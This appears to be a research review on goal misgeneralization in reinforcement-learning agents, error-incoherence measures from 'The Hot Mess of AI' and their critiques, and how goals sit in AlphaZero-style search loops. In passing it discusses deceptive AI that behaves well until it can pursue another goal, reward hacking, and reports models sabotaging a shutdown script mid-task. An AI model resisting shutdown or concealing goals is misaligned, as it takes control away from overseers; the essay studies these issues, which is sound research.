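Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had also learned a proxy, but it could still have been the same one as the actor's, since in the normal game the goals of moving right and of reaching the end wall both lead an agent to stop at the wall.

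To separate the two, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent trying to maximize those estimates would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

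This rules out one simple account, in which the agent plans its moves using the critic as its evaluator, though the actor may still contain a different evaluator. The result also means that the score an engineer can most easily read off the network does not describe the goal the agent pursues.

### Stable preferences in 108 maze agents

The agents in these experiments each had one or two proxy goals that the researchers had anticipated. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked more broadly whether an agent that has learned to reach one kind of object has consistent preferences among objects it has never had to choose between.

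The experiment used 108 agents with feedforward networks, trained with PPO. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid in which about one square in five was a wall. The agent received 1 point for reaching its goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps. The goal objects combined three colors (red, blue and black) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents each learned to reach one of the 12 objects. The other 96 were copies of these agents, trained further with a red or black goal.

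For the tests, the researchers added one new color and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of nearly three million episodes across all agents. The agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so they had not directly learned what to do with two.

Brown and Young then gave each object a single score $V$ for each agent, like a chess player's Elo rating. The predicted probability that the agent reaches object $A$ before object $B$ is

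$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

An option with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of being preferred, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance. The scores work only if the agent's choices are consistent. If it prefers $A$ to $B$ 64% of the time and $B$ to $C$ 64% of the time, it must prefer $A$ to $C$ 76% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences.

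The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time on average across 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. This average excludes pairs in which the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. An agent that wandered at random would usually produce such near-ties, so the average is little evidence of how often agents wander. The agents also failed to pursue most objects, and many episodes ended before they reached either one. But when they showed a clear preference, it usually fitted a consistent ranking.

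The rankings depended on the objects' features. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Across all the agents, shape usually mattered more than color, whereas color mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' experiment with a yellow gem. Black, which was also the color of the walls, mattered least. The proxy an agent learns thus depends on details such as the network and how the objects are drawn.

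Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it developed only a weak preference for the new one. An agent that switched from a red diamond to a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

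Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of training. A vector $\phi$ marks an object's color and shape, a vector $w$ holds ten numbers that training changes, and a fixed matrix $S$ describes how easily the network learns each feature. The object's value is $\phi \cdot S w$. Training on a goal $g$ until it has little more effect changes $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g\rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g$$

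where $1/\tau$ is the value at which training stops raising the goal further. The numerator is the gap between that level and the goal's current value.

Suppose $S$ is the identity matrix, $1/\tau$ is 2 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red diamond raises "red" and "diamond" to 1 each. A red cross then has a value of 1 because it is red, which is 1 short of 2. Training on the red cross splits this gap equally, raising "red" to 1.5 and "cross" to 0.5. Without the first stage, "cross" would have reached 1. "Diamond" stays at 1 because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

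Using only an agent's training history, the fitted model predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how the researchers treated episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance. This partly confirms Millidge's expectation that we can predict an amortized agent's behavior in new conditions from its training data. However, fitting the model required tens of thousands of measurements from similar agents in the same kind of maze, and the behavior it predicts includes pursuing goals that training had stopped rewarding.

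Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so we cannot use their results to measure an agent's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variation between repeated attempts.

### How a policy can pursue one goal without searching

A network computes all its responses with the same weights, which were shaped by one training objective. If many responses depend on a shared feature, an error in that feature changes all of them in the same way. The prediction of scattered errors relied on the assumption that each response goes wrong independently, which does not hold in this case.

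For the mouse, such a feature could be the direction of the top right corner. Let $c_a(s)$ measure how closely a move $a$ points towards the corner from situation $s$, and let $\ell_a(s)$ be 1 if the way is open and 0 if there is a wall. The network could score each move by

$$\mathrm{score}(a \mid s) = \alpha\, c_a(s) + \beta\, \ell_a(s)$$

with a large $\beta$, so that walls rule moves out, and output the move with the highest score. Like Q-learning, this is amortized despite the argmax, since it compares no routes. In open mazes, the mouse would head for the corner from almost anywhere, and an observer would say that it wants to get there.

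Langosco and colleagues point out that agents trained in too few environments tend to memorize sequences of actions, which break down under new conditions. With 100,000 different levels, an agent is more likely to learn a rule that works in all of them, because one rule is much easier to store than 100,000 routes. Varied training can therefore give an agent a robust wrong goal along with robust skills, if all the levels share the same proxy.

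Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a mechanism much like this formula in a trained network. The network predicts a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and previous turns. One group of features represents the current intersection and raises the probability of moves that are legal there. Another feature, called a goal compass, represents the direction of the destination and raises the probability of moves towards it. When the researchers disabled the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations. This network had learned the intended goal, but a compass that pointed to the wrong place would direct every ride there.

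Simply moving towards a target does not solve every maze. Langosco and colleagues generated their mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which normally leaves many dead ends and exactly one route between any two squares. A mouse that only moved towards the corner would often get stuck, so their network must have also computed something about the walls. It may have learned to recognize dead ends, or it may have traced routes in its layers, which would be a form of search. Brown and Young's open mazes are less demanding, and a tendency to move towards each valued feature could explain most of what their agents did.

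The experiments show that agents without a built-in planner can consistently pursue wrong goals, but neither study examined its networks closely enough to rule out an internal search. Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the critic's estimate, which does not show the steps of the computation. Brown and Young measured only choices, and a planner with a stable evaluator would also produce consistent scores. Whether these agents pursue wrong goals without any search is still open, although later researchers have edited the internals of a maze network of this kind.

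### Behavioral tests for search

*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) describes Edward Tolman's detour experiments, in which rats learned three paths of different lengths to food. The experimenters then blocked the shortest path and checked whether the rats chose the second shortest. A rat that had only learned a habit of taking the shortest path should need new trial and error, while a rat that plans can switch at once.

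Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, applied this idea to networks that predict taxi routes. On ordinary trips, the networks found valid routes and usually the shortest ones, but they performed much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours. In the hardest version, a program replaces three quarters of the moves with the legal move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, as long as the taxi can still reach its destination within the move limit. Beckmann and colleagues report that in this version, a network trained on shortest paths reached the destination in 0.0% of rides and one trained on slightly varied shortest paths in 0.2%. A network trained on random walks, which include many roundabout routes, succeeded in 63.1%.

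Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate internal map of the intersections and streets in the random-walk network, so its errors on unfamiliar routes are not a clear case of stored responses failing. They came mostly from losing track of the taxi's position, because the representations of different intersections overlap and interfere with each other. The problem was worst when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of training situations were like this, compared with 5.4% in one of the tests. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on the detour test rose to 71.9%.

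So a blocked route can mislead us about whether an agent searches. A planner that loses track of its position will fail even if its search works perfectly. A policy with a compass can succeed without searching, because the compass still points to the destination after every forced move. A better test would use a layout unlike any in the agent's training, with an obstacle that makes it move away from its goal first.

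A new shortcut tests the same ability without penalizing the agent for taking its usual route. If a gap opens in a wall far from the mouse, a planner with an accurate transition model should change its first move whenever the gap makes another route shorter. An amortized policy that responds mainly to nearby walls should change its route only near the gap, if at all. The gap should not lie in the direction of the goal, because a policy that just heads in that direction could take the mouse through it by chance. Even with this precaution, an early change of route would not prove that the agent plans, because a network that sees the whole maze may have learned to recognize useful gaps.

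Extra computing time is a more direct test for networks that can run for longer before they act, since a search can use the time to examine more plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) examines two such networks, which play a puzzle game where the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. With more thinking steps before the first move, the larger network solved harder levels. The smaller network also solved some additional levels, but these did not get harder as the number of steps rose, which suggests that it can plan only to a limited extent.

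More time could also help a network for reasons other than search, such as by letting it form a clearer representation of the level. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks the only entrance to a corridor with another box and target at the end. An agent that looks ahead should instead push the box out of the way and enter the corridor. The researchers gave their agent five thinking steps before its first move and tracked how its internal plan changed during them. They present the results as evidence that the agent uses the extra time to search.

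This test cannot be used on the feedforward networks of Langosco and colleagues and of Brown and Young, because they cannot run for longer. For them, the most useful behavioral evidence would come from mazes where following a compass leads into a dead end and the correct first move depends on a wall or gap many squares away. If their success rate fell steadily as that distance grew, it would suggest that they rely on local cues or can look only a few steps ahead. Only examining the network itself could distinguish between these two explanations.

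## Measuring whether failures are consistent or erratic

A mouse fails consistently if it runs to the empty corner in every new maze, and erratically if it gets stuck somewhere different each time. We have to watch many attempts to tell which it is doing. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran each language model on the same tasks at least 30 times and split its error into a part that stayed the same across runs and a part that varied. They wanted to know whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

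Millidge counts language models as amortized, so the study is relevant to the prediction that amortized agents fail erratically. However, the reasoning that newer models write before answering may work as a kind of search.

### The measure on a single question

Let $y$ be the right answer, $f$ the model's answer on one attempt and $\bar f$ its average answer over many attempts, all written as vectors. The expected squared error then has two parts:

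$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from variation between attempts.

On a question with four options, where A is correct, each answer is a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the others.

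| Behavior | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses all four equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Chooses A half the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the average answer is (½, ½, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the right answer is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and each actual answer is equally far from the average. The second model scatters its answers, while the third chooses the same wrong option whenever it errs, yet both score 0.5. The measure therefore does not distinguish a model that errs in scattered ways from one that sometimes pursues a single wrong goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time and to the empty corner otherwise could look as erratic as one that wanders.

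The score also depends heavily on how often the model errs. If it errs with probability $e$ and always chooses B when it does, the bias² is $2e^2$ and the error is $2e$, so error-incoherence is $1-e$. If it spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, the score is $1-2e/3$. With an error rate of 10%, the scores are 0.90 and 0.93, so rare errors look incoherent even if the model always makes the same wrong choice. A model that never chooses A and picks among the wrong options at random scores only 0.33.

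For a whole benchmark, the researchers average the bias and variance over the questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answers to the same tenth of the questions scores 0. A model with a 10% chance of choosing the wrong answer B on every question has the same accuracy but scores 0.9.

The main results on multiple-choice questions use a different version of the measure based on KL divergence. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities, which lets the most common answer dominate. Suppose a model chooses A in 60% of attempts and B in 40%. Its error-incoherence is 0.6 with squared error but above 0.99 with the KL version. Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models to give a probability for each option, which makes such extreme scores less likely, and they report similar trends with both versions.

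### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were frontier models in the summer of 2025, and Qwen3, a family of open-weight models in several sizes. Two of the benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU, consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each question, the researchers sampled three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. They also ran the models 30 times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and calculated the error from the unit tests that each attempt passed or failed. Finally, they used a set of questions about attitudes relevant to safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected.

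Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task and for every frontier model. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence. A similar split by number of actions on SWE-bench gave the same result.

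A critic on LessWrong argued that this comparison still does not isolate the effect of reasoning. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, whereas a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts by any model would then end in more varied answers because of the questions. Length would still correlate with error-incoherence, but this would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

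Difficulty complicates measurements of consistency in other agents too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs with four models. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions across repeated attempts at a task, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when it took four or more. On the hardest tasks, however, the relationship reversed for three of the four models, so consistent behavior on a hard task may just mean that the agent repeats a mistake.

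The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by difficulty, measured by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions. Errors therefore became less incoherent with size on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones. Errors on the hardest questions also tended to become more incoherent with size on GPQA and in the Gemma 3 family, but not with Llama 3 on MMLU.

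*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, objects that the paper's abstract emphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent. In most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as model size increased. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. One of the researchers replied that the relationship is complex, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two other lines of evidence, the experiment with an imitated optimizer (described below) and a small survey. In the survey, five people ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The survey adds little because it recorded impressions of general coherence and didn't measure how anything fails.

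Developers can also set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every frontier model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

Combining attempts had a stronger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance of an average of $E$ answers fell in proportion to $1/E$, and the bias stayed the same. In the example where a model chooses A half the time and B otherwise, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.5 to about 0.016 and error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03. The average would still give A and B about equal weight, but it would vary little from one group of answers to the next. An agent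 acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next.

### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

In the experiment most relevant to search and amortization, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to copy the steps of a hand-written optimizer. They then let the networks run on their own outputs. The optimizer had to minimize a function of four variables,

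$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b)$$

whose lowest point is $b$. The matrix $A$ determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. Its condition number was 50, which means that the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. From its current position $x$, the optimizer takes a step of fixed length in the direction of steepest descent:

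$$u = -0.005\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad g = A(x-b)$$

The researchers recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps from random starting points, which gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the next step. They wrote both as strings of digits and trained the networks to predict the step's digits from the position's. The networks ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters.

During training, the networks saw only positions that the optimizer had visited. In the test, a network predicted a step, the program added it to the position, and the network received the result as its next input. An error in one step therefore changed every later input. After 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, the researchers compared the end points $z_i$ with the minimum. Bias² measures how far the average end point $\bar z$ is from $b$, and variance measures how widely the end points spread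 around that average:

$$\text{bias}^2 = \lVert \bar z-b\rVert_A^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert_A^2$$

The subscript $A$ means that the measure weights distance more heavily in directions where the function is steeper. A network whose runs all ended at the same wrong point would have only bias, like the mouse that always goes to the empty corner.

Error-incoherence rose during the runs in every network. The smaller networks eventually lost the correct path and stalled, which reduced their variance, so their error-incoherence levelled off at a lower value. The larger networks followed the optimizer's path for longer, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Suppose a small network has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 1, while a large one has 0.01 and 0.1. The total error falls from 2 to 0.11, but error-incoherence (variance divided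 by total error) rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

This is a test of amortized optimization because the networks learned from cases that an optimizer had already solved. At run time they received a position and returned a step, without any instruction to evaluate $f$ or compute its slope. Any information they had about $A$ and $b$ was stored in their weights. In their blog post, the researchers describe the experiment as essentially training a "mesa-optimizer", but under Hubinger and colleagues' definition a mesa-optimizer has to search through options internally. Here the correct step is a fairly simple function of the position, so a network can learn it without comparing any options. The original optimizer doesn't compare plans either, since it only follows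 the local slope.

The experiment shows how amortized responses can drift. If something pushes the original optimizer off its path, it calculates the slope at the new position and heads for the minimum. A network can do this only where its learned function is accurate, and the function may not be accurate at the unfamiliar positions the network's own errors take it to. Different starting points lead to different errors, so the runs end in different places.

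However, the networks had no wrong goal to learn in this experiment, because all the training data came from one function and no proxy minimum could fit it as well as the real one. RobertM points out that the bias of the small networks came from a lack of ability, not from a propensity to do something else. The point where a network stalls on the way to $b$ is not its goal. Testing what kind of goal a network learns would require training data compatible with at least two minima and a test that distinguishes between them.

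The variance in this experiment also differs from that in the language-model tests. The networks always output the most probable digit, so another run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place, and all the variance came from differences between starting points. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends separating variance between repeated runs of the same task from variance between tasks, because an agent can be erratic across tasks without being erratic on any single one.

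A high error-incoherence score in this experiment also doesn't necessarily mean that a network is a poor optimizer. The original optimizer never shortens its steps, so it keeps jumping across the minimum once it gets close. Runs from different starting points would end very near $b$ but on different sides of it, so their average would be even nearer. A perfect copy of the optimizer would then have a tiny total error but an error-incoherence close to 1.

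### Critiques of the measure and the researchers' replies

RobertM mainly objects that the study defines incoherence as a ratio but draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, but RobertM sees no reason to infer that it would not pursue goals contrary to human interests. A broken model that gave the same output for every input would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also says the paper ignores the possibility of a deceptive AI, which behaves as intended only until it has an opportunity to pursue another goal.

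*The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence" in its conference abstract, but the researchers have since changed it to "error-incoherence". One of them agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers also revised their blog post after conceding that it overstated some of the implications for alignment.

They still stood by the argument itself. In a longer reply, one researcher pointed out that AI companies work to reduce their models' total error, but put no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. That division is therefore worth measuring. The researcher also argued that a powerful model whose errors were mostly variance would be safer than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any unintended goal would be less likely to persist from one run to the next. A deceptive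 AI's failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

The four-option example shows a gap in this defense. A model that errs on one attempt in ten and always chooses B when it does has an error-incoherence of 0.9, although its wrong answer never changes. If B were a harmful action, each copy of the model would rarely take it, but all the copies that erred would take the same one. A deceptive AI's bias would appear in the measurements only if the tests included a situation where it stopped behaving well.

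Variation need not be a fault, either. One reader of RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any pattern. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, name ambiguous questions and indifference between the options as two other innocent causes. In one of their examples, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. The sabotage largely disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, which suggests that the models had interpreted the original prompt differently on different attempts.

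To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and another language model sorted the responses into groups that contradict each other. If a share $p_k$ of the responses falls into group $k$, the spread is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions the model takes. This measure separates the two cases that error-incoherence confuses. A model that alternates evenly between A and B takes two positions, and one that chooses all four options equally often takes four. The measure doesn't show which of the positions is wrong, so it complements the division into bias and variance and cannot replace it.

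By this measure, models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged only about 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on Hägele and colleagues' raw data. It is therefore unclear whether more capable models fail less consistently or whether that finding depends on the choice of the ratio.

The same study found much more contradiction in models deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of examples. Asked 20 times to describe itself, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code described five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?" This looks more like a learned association than a stable character with goals. The insecure-code model also lost 16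 points on a mathematics test, so some of its contradictions may come from general damage to the model. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored normal consistency in two other fine-tuned models, which had learned to give politically slanted answers about economics.

Conversely, an agent that fails the same way every time does not necessarily have a wrong goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated runs of agents from 11 model families. Agents that always failed a task tended to take the wrong path consistently, and their choice of path varied less than that of agents that sometimes succeeded. The paper interprets this consistent failure as a lack of capability. High bias can therefore come from a missing skill or a proxy goal, and telling them apart requires another test, such as Shah and colleagues' check of whether a little tuning would enable the model to do the intended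 task.

### Erratic failures in amortized agents

Hägele and colleagues recognize that their results depend on having trained or tested the models on the right objective. They divide bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the average deviation of the model's behavior from the training objective, and the second is the deviation of the training objective from the one the developers intended. The researchers believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They expect it to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because greater capability should drive both the variance and the first part towards zero. The model would then do the wrong thing more and more consistently. They therefore conclude that reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its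 developers wanted, deserves relatively more attention.

Goal misgeneralization is a form of bias. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct, and the agent's large bias appeared only after the researchers moved the coin. Hägele and colleagues did not test for such a change, so their finding that larger models can have little bias doesn't show whether those models would pursue proxy goals under new conditions.

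The results support one part of the case for expecting erratic failures from amortized agents, which is that errors can build up over a long series of responses and lead different attempts to different outcomes. But such an agent could still have a stable wrong goal, since Brown and Young's maze agents had consistent preferences among objects they never had to choose between in training. An amortized agent could prefer the same wrong object every time and still often get lost on the way, so a measurement based only on where it ended up would not separate the wrong preference from the navigation errors.

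The study also did not compare amortized agents with planners. In the synthetic experiment, the researchers could have given a planner either the exact function or a learned model of it, and run the planner from the same starting points. With the exact function, the planner should correct its errors at each step, but with a learned model it might drift too. Without that comparison, the study cannot rule out that error-incoherence rises on long tasks for any agent that relies on learned components.

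## Where the goal sits when search and learned responses are combined

Many of the strongest AI systems combine search with learned responses. They use the learned responses to decide which plans to examine, search among those plans, and then train the responses on what the search found. A wrong goal could therefore be in the part that scores outcomes, in the responses that suggest actions, or in both, and correcting one may leave the other unchanged.

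### AlphaZero's loop

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$, the policy output gives each move $a$ a probability $P(s,a)$, and the value output $v$ predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The policy output serves as the policy network, which supplies the proposals, and the value output serves as the value network, the evaluator.

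To choose a move in training, AlphaZero simulates 800 lines of play. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through a growing tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, give the rule for choosing moves within the tree. With one slowly growing factor written as a constant $c$, each simulation takes the move with the highest

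$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that took move $a$ from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions they led to. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits.

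Each finished game then provides training data. If $\pi_a$ is the share of visits that move $a$ received and $z$ is the final result, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log P(s,a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the value network predict results, and the second makes the policy network copy the search's choices. The improved network guides the search in the next games. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 28 without losing any.

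The goal of winning appears in three places in this system. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search uses the actual result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The value network holds a learned version of the same goal for unfinished positions. The policy network doesn't score outcomes, but the moves it proposes reflect what earlier searches favored. MuZero's search has no access to the rules, so it always uses the learned value, even for positions where the game would be over. Nothing else in the search can correct that value if it is wrong.

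Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions cancels out the value network's errors, while the search method in Stockfish can carry the largest error up to the final decision. But averaging helps only if the errors differ between positions. If a mouse's value network has learned to give high scores for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, it overrates every position near the corner, so the average is wrong too.

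### Moves the search never tries

Suppose $c$ is 1.5, the search has made 100 visits from the current position, and the policy network gives an untried move a probability of 0.001. MuZero starts untried moves at $Q = 0$, on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome and 1 the best, so the move's score is just its bonus, $1.5 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.015$. The search will not try this move while another move scores above 0.015.

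If the favorite's score stays near 0.6, the bonus takes about 160,000 visits to match it. MuZero's growing factor would reduce this to roughly 55,000, still far more than the 800 simulations of a normal search. A move with a probability of 0.05 would get its first visit after about 64 visits.

Suppose engineers discover that a mouse with this kind of planner heads for the corner. They replace its value network with one that correctly scores the cheese but keep the old policy network. At a junction, the old network gives a probability of 0.999 to the corridor that leads to the corner and 0.001 to the one that leads to the cheese. The new value network gives the corner corridor 0 and the cheese corridor 1, but the search uses that 1 only after it tries the cheese corridor. Until then, $Q$ is 0 for both, so the rule compares $0.999/(1+N)$ with 0.001, where $N$ counts visits to the corner corridor.

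The first visit to the cheese corridor therefore comes after about 1,000 visits to the other corridor. With 800 simulations per move, the mouse still runs to the corner, although its evaluator now has the right goal. The cheese corridor would have the most visits only after about 2,000 simulations. If the old policy had given the cheese corridor a probability of 0.05, about 40 simulations would have been enough.

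The numbers depend on the starting value of untried moves. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to 1, a value of 0 means a draw, so a search that starts untried moves at 0 would sooner abandon a losing move that the policy favors. More training could also correct the policy's proposals. AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each training search, so the search tries some moves the policy would otherwise rule out. Removing the old policy's guidance is riskier, because He and colleagues found that MuZero's search failed completely without such guidance in two of their three tasks.

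### How copying a search copies its goal

The term that trains the policy network, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log P(s,a)$, is smallest when the policy's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. Neither winning nor cheese appears in it. If the evaluator scores the corner highest, most visits go to routes that end there, and training makes the policy more likely to propose those routes. Eventually, the mouse would still run to the corner even if engineers deleted the value network and the search.

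*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) calls this kind of training expert iteration. A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast network is the apprentice that imitates it. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search, which produces better moves to imitate. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the result as a cycle of mutual improvement. The cycle improves the agent at whatever the evaluator scores, so it can also make the agent better at pursuing a proxy goal. It may even keep the proxy from being corrected, because once the policy rarely proposes other routes, the agent rarely takes them, and the value network gets little data that could correct its estimates of them.

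How much ability moves into the policy varies by task. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's policy network played Atari games well without search, and that the benefit of search levelled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search". But in Go, performance kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a program whose benchmark Elo rating rose from 1,658 with the policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Replacing the evaluator should therefore change an agent's behavior much more in chess or Go than in a typical Atari game.

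### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can copy a strong search, using Stockfish 16 as the teacher. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single machine 8,864 days. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

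The program plays the legal move with the highest network prediction. It doesn't examine any later positions, so it is amortized in the same way as Q-learning. The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network could not have just memorized the answers.

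Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
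| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The programs differ in their training and in how much of a game's history they receive, so small rating gaps mean little. But the transformer was rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, its teacher, which corresponds to Stockfish scoring about 91% of the points in a match. Learned responses can therefore capture much of what a search finds, though in this case they did not capture all of it.

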